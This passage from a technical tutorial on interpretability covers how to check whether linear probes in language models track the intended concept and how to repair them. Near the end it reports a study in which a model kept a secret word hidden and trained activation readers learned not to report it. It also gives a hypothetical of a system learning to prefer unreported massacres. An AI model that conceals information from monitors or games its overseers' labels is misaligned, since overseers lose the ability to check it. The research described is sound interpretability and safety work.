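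*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) later removed the need for outside labels. It searched for labels that a pretrained model could predict well from one another, then fine-tuned the model on them. On several standard tasks, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. It failed for an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, because that concept wasn't prominent in the model. A model's features can therefore be used to correct labels for a prominent concept, but not to identify which unusual concept a person has in mind.

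### The pointers problem

So far, an outside check could settle whether the intended concept applies, at least in principle. For many things people value, it's less clear what that check would be. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer but don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy.

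One of his examples is an AI system that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds. One world has a massacre that reaches the news, another has a massacre that nobody reports, and a third has none. The person ranks the first world low because the pictures include mass graves, but can't tell the other two apart. The labels fit "no massacres in the news" perfectly, so the system may learn to prefer massacres that stay hidden. More rankings of similar pictures would repeat the mistake.

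Showing the person what is missing from the pictures would help, but the system would first have to know that it matters. Wentworth's strongest argument is that the person's concepts may be undefined outside their own model of the world, and that model may be inaccurate. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. A system with an accurate model of the world has no variable for that, so it has nothing to show them. If the system plans with the person's model instead, its predictions will be poor wherever that model is wrong.

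Similar gaps occur with concepts other than ghosts. An eighteenth-century reader might ask whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat. A modern answer about whether animals can suffer probably addresses what the reader cares about, but replacing "soul" with "capacity to suffer" is a judgement that no label for "soul" can settle.

Everyday experience with chatbots suggests that capable language models already have the concepts people mean by ordinary words, including vague ones. But the model still has to use the right concept, and somebody has to pick it out from similar ones, such as "what this person would approve of" or, when the intended concept is truth, "what most people believe". These give the same answers as the intended concept except when the people in question are mistaken.

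### Do capable models converge on human concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many concepts reflect patterns in the world that any capable learner would find useful. Examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien that thinks very differently should have a reason to group them together. If the same holds for most of what people care about, much of the pointers problem reduces to finding the matching concept in the model.

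*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* adds that a system's planner has to be able to use any fact about the world, because it's unclear in advance which facts will matter. The system should therefore come to store its concepts in a consistent format, and people who worked out that format could read all the concepts.

Evidence on scale gives this some support. In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both separated in the same direction, as expected if truth had become more prominent than wording. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that larger models converge on similar features even when they process different kinds of data, such as text and images. It compares summaries of how each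 network's output responds to small changes in its input, rather than the activations themselves.

The results of editing facts in models are evidence against a single, orderly store of concepts. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still didn't mention the tower when prompted about Rome. Changing a fact about cheese also didn't change it for particular cheeses. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that the models of the time were not capable enough, or that researchers hadn't yet found the right structure. Either explanation may be correct, but the hypothesis that such a store exists is hard to test if every failure can be attributed to insufficient capability.

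Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Most of the vision models mentioned earlier picked the cat as the odd one out, while most people picked the starfish. The hypothesis is most plausible for concepts such as trees and handles, which help predict many other things. It is less plausible for "condescending" as one museum's staff use the word, and even *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* accepts that human values may be too incoherent to correspond to anything definite. If models do converge, a second model also becomes a weaker check on the first, because the two are more likely to make the same mistakes.

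## Testing a specification and repairing it

A probe can do well on ordinary test examples and still have any of the faults described above. The five further tests below help to expose them. Running them in order makes sense because a probe that fails an early test needs repair before the later ones are worth running.

| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | The score isn't just luck or memorising | The probe may detect a confound |
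| Conflict examples | The probe depends little on the confound tested | It may depend on other confounds |
| A new source | The probe works in a second setting | Both settings may share a confound |
| Other subsets of the labels | The result doesn't hinge on a few examples | All the labels may share a confound |
| Removing or changing the direction | The model's output depends on that direction | The direction may still include a confound |

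Suppose the robot's owner trained a probe for "has a handle" on photographs in which most cups with handles stood on saucers and most cups without handles didn't.

### Arbitrary labels

In the simplest version of the test, the user shuffles all the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Any accuracy above chance then comes from luck or from selecting the best of many probes. If only luck were involved, the real labels would give a better result than all of 99 shuffles 1 time in 100.

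A stricter version tests for memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted probes that use the language model ELMo's activations to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognising individual words. A linear probe scored 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% but its real score by only 0.1 points.

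The robot's owner can do the same by giving a random label to each of ten cups photographed many times. If a probe trained on these labels predicts them on new photographs of the same cups, the score on the real labels may also come from recognising individual cups. The final test then needs cups that weren't in the training photographs.

Shuffling labels can also test for a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes detected only an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe that detected only position would have scored equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels, with AUC higher by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other. For the cups,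 the owner would shuffle the labels separately among cups with saucers and cups without.

The gap between real and control scores is more useful for comparing probes than as a pass mark. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random word labels, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. The paper argues that a model's activations may contain the information needed for a random task, so success on that task needn't come from the probe alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether a successful probe reveals what a model can do or has learned the task from its labels.

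### Conflict examples: a worked case

For the handle probe, the conflict examples are cups with handles but no saucer, and handleless cups on saucers. Adding them to the training set changes the probe's direction, as it did with the striped objects, but their first use is to test the probe.

Suppose the probe is right on 95% of ordinary test photographs and on 22 of 40 conflict examples, or 55%. For a share p of n examples, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

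[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here that is (0.598 ± 0.161)/1.096, or about 40% to 69%. Even the upper limit is far below 95%, so the small sample doesn't explain the drop, and the owner shouldn't use the probe yet.

The probe probably scored near 50% because it responds to both saucers and handles, not because it is guessing. A probe that detected only saucers would get all 40 wrong, and one that detected only handles would get about 38 right.

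The 95% looked reassuring because ordinary photographs contain few conflict cases. If 5% of the photographs are conflict cases, a probe that is right on 97.1% of the others and 55% of the conflict cases is right 95% of the time overall. In a kitchen where 30% of the cups are conflict cases, the same probe would be right only 84% of the time.

The next step is to split the errors by type. Suppose the probe recognised handles on 18 of the 20 cups that had handles and no saucer, but wrongly found them on 16 of the 20 handleless cups. Raising the cut-off may be enough if the handleless cups still score lower than the cups with handles, but if the scores overlap, the probe needs a new direction. Either repair uses the 40 examples, so the owner needs new ones for the next test. If the repaired probe gets 37 of 40 new conflict examples right, the interval is 80% to 97%, and the owner has to decide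 whether accuracy as low as 80% would be acceptable.

### A new source and other subsets

Conflict examples only test confounds that somebody has thought of. Data from a new source can expose others if they differ between sources. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention networks that recognised pneumonia partly from metal markers specific to each hospital. X-rays from another hospital would reveal that reliance.

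*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a problem that test examples from a second hospital might not reveal. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. If the second hospital also uses drains, the classifier will probably do well there but still miss untreated patients. Detecting this failure requires conflict examples, which here are X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

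For the fourth test, the user fits several probes to different random halves of the labels and runs them on unlabelled photographs from the kitchen. Whenever two yes-or-no probes disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the photographs, the user knows, without labelling any, that the two probes' average error on the whole set is at least 15%. Agreement is weaker evidence that the probes are right, since every half may contain the same link between handles and saucers.

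### Why a readable feature may go unused

A direction that detects handles very well has no effect on the output if every later layer gives the handle information a weight of zero. That information may still be present because an earlier layer used it, or because it occurs together with something the later layers use.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the language model BERT. The researchers fitted a linear probe, removed its directions from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing information about the type of word (noun, verb and so on) lowered it from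 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the property.

In that experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, removing the features that mark the starts and ends of phrases lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore depend on the task, so the user should run this test on the behaviour they care about.

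*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing only the probe's direction, as many researchers do, can mislead in two ways. Suppose a network stores the handle number twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers use the first copy, the behaviour fails even though the second copy still holds the information. If they use the second copy, the behaviour doesn't change even though the model depends on the information.

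Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked. On two of the three artificial tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' accuracy above chance by at most 5%. Removing up to 100 directions reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 4%. The earlier near-zero results therefore came from incomplete removal. In larger pretrained models, the removal was often still incomplete after 256 directions, so those results probably understate how much the models rely on the information.

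The difference of means is a better direction to remove. In the example with two copies, it is (1, 1), and removing it deletes both. More generally, removing it makes the two class averages equal, so logistic regression on the same data can no longer use the activations to predict the class. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this in practice. In two of its three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the repeated-probe method, so the damage from that method was not evidence that the model used the property. Removing random directions did not do more damage than mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, or LEACE, a related method that changes the activations as little as possible.

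In a sound version of the test, the user therefore removes the difference of means, fits a new probe to check that the information has gone, and compares the change in behaviour with the effect of removing random directions. Measuring unrelated behaviour also helps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the change in the target output by the average change in all the others, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of general damage. If removing the handle direction lowers the success rate for grasping handles by 40 percentage points and for other objects by an average of 2, the ratio is 20.

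A detector can be useful even if it fails this test. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe for toxic text and which contributed to the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed the next word every time and left the probe's score at 102. A moderator can still use this probe to flag toxic text, but can't change the output by editing the features that matter only to the probe. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

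### Refitting on balanced data

If the user can label conflict examples, the simplest repair is to refit the readout on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained on biased data, such as the photographs of land birds and water birds on mostly matching backgrounds. They replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on separate data containing equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. To use more of the data, they fitted the layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

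The "worst group" in the table is the combination with the lowest accuracy:

| Task and confound | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 98.1%, 94.2% | 74.9%, 92.9% |
| Blond hair; gender | 95.3%, 91.3% | 46.9%, 88.3% |
| Contradictory sentences; words such as "no" | 82.8%, 82.1% | 65.9%, 74.7% |
| Toxic comments; groups mentioned | 92.1%, 87.2% | 55.6%, 70.1% |

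The repair works because the networks had learned both the intended concept and the confound, but gave the confound too much weight. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds classified birds on plain grey backgrounds with a worst-group accuracy of 94%. The average accuracy falls because the background helps on ordinary photographs. In follow-up work from 2022, Izmailov and colleagues found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist confounds.

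Refitting failed when the network had hardly learned the concept. In one test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. The digit was so much easier to learn that a new last layer fitted to balanced data could not reliably identify the vehicle.

### Classifiers that disagree

Lee and colleagues' method needs very few labelled conflict examples, provided the user has unlabelled data in which the confounded features sometimes occur separately. It trains two classifiers on one shared network to fit the existing labels while giving statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data. If every labelled cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, one classifier may learn the animal and the other the background. A person then labels the pictures on which the classifiers disagree most, such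 as a cow in the desert, and the method keeps the classifier that gets more of them right.

Rewarding independence between classifiers works better than rewarding disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled cups are split equally among the four combinations of handle and saucer. A handle classifier and a saucer classifier agree half the time, and knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A handle classifier and its opposite disagree on every cup, but both depend on the handle, so the pair offers no choice between handle and saucer.

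With bird photographs whose background always matched the label, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82%, compared with 35% for two classifiers trained separately. With four extra labels, it did better than two other methods, including Kirichenko and colleagues' refitting, did with 128. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, ordinary training did no better than guessing. The method reached over 75%, probably because its second classifier had to use something other than the digit.

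The method did worse on hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy was 55%, while a rival method reached 81% when the researchers used labels for the confound to choose its settings, and 41% when they didn't. The final choice can also only be as good as the better of the two classifiers. If one has learned "saucer" and the other "patterned cup", extra labels will show that both are bad but won't produce a handle detector.

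Choosing between two classifiers with a few labels instead of one makes human error less likely to change the result. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the better classifier is right on all five examples, a majority of five labels picks the worse classifier less than 1% of the time.

### Deleting features by hand

Sometimes no conflict examples are available. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels fitted gender as well as profession. A linear classifier on the small language model Pythia-70M was 61.9% accurate on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

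Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero.
2. Show a person the features that matter most, with texts on which each one is strongly active and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to zero.
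4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original labels with those features still at zero.

The researchers inspected 67 features and removed 55, many of them related to gender:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
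| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT therefore almost matched training on balanced labels without using any. The person supplied the missing information by judging features instead of examples, much as people pruned the patterns in part graphs. Single neurons were too hard to interpret to be judged this way. Even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

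This is a favourable case, because gender is easy to recognise in a feature and the model is tiny. Later work has mostly turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) measures how much removing features closes the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced labels. By that measure, the human edit scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automatic version picks which features to remove with a probe for the confound, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, so it needs gender labels that the original didn't. Its results are therefore little evidence that people can find an unknown confound in a large model.

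The result also depends on the autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a different training method consistently improved the score on Pythia-160M. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders for image models from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on the output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. A list of features to delete is therefore valid for only one autoencoder, and anyone who replaces that autoencoder has to inspect the features again.

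### When to fine-tune instead

Collecting more labels for a probe stops being worthwhile when its accuracy on conflict examples levels off below what the task needs. Suppose the owner refits the handle probe on 100, 200 and 400 balanced photographs, tries several layers, and gets 68%, 71% and 71% on new conflict examples. The model probably has no usable linear feature for handles. If the task needs 90%, the next step is to collect data for fine-tuning. If accuracy is still rising at 400, the owner can label more photographs for the probe, which takes less work than fine-tuning.

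Kirichenko and colleagues give an example of this limit, using pictures where an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified them by shape 21% of the time. Refitting only the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Full training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 60%, so the data should include ordinary examples if the model still has to handle them.

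Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for balanced data. Training the whole network on the bird photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 92% with balanced backgrounds, 74% when 95% of the backgrounds matched the birds, and 38% when all did. Similarly, a thousand more photographs of cups with handles, all on saucers, would teach the network to rely on the saucers again.

### Retesting after an update

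A probe or steering vector is fitted to one version of a model, and an update can change how the model represents the same concept. Suppose a handle used to produce the activation (1, 0), and the probe detects handles by checking whether the first entry exceeds 0.7. If the updated model represents a handle as (0.6, 0.8), the old probe misses every handle, although the new model represents handles just as clearly. Some vectors still work after further training. For example, persona vectors from early in pretraining steered the finished chat model. But the user can find out whether a particular probe or vector still works only by testing it.

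*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows that retraining a reader on the new version can also go wrong. The readers were language models trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, which had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. In the clearest experiment, a reader trained on the original model, before it learned any secret, named the word in 94% of cases. Readers trained on models with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on models with the same secret in only 35%. The word was still detectable inside the failing readers, which had apparently learned not to report it. Linear probes are far less flexible than these readers, so they are less likely to fail in this way.

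Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes that were almost perfect, but the training and test data contained activations from the same versions of the model. They point out that this result doesn't show that a probe would work on a new version.

The causal test needs repeating too, even if the probe's accuracy hasn't changed. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) refitted probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two language models, subtracting the scores of control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's. Probe performance usually rose steadily, but the training loss's dependence on the probes' directions peaked once for some concepts and rose repeatedly for others.

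The labels describe the photographs or texts, so they remain valid after a model update. The robot's owner should keep the labelled photographs themselves, with the conflict examples and the photographs from other kitchens in a separate test set. After each update, the owner can run the old probe on the test set and, if it fails, refit it within minutes on the training photographs.
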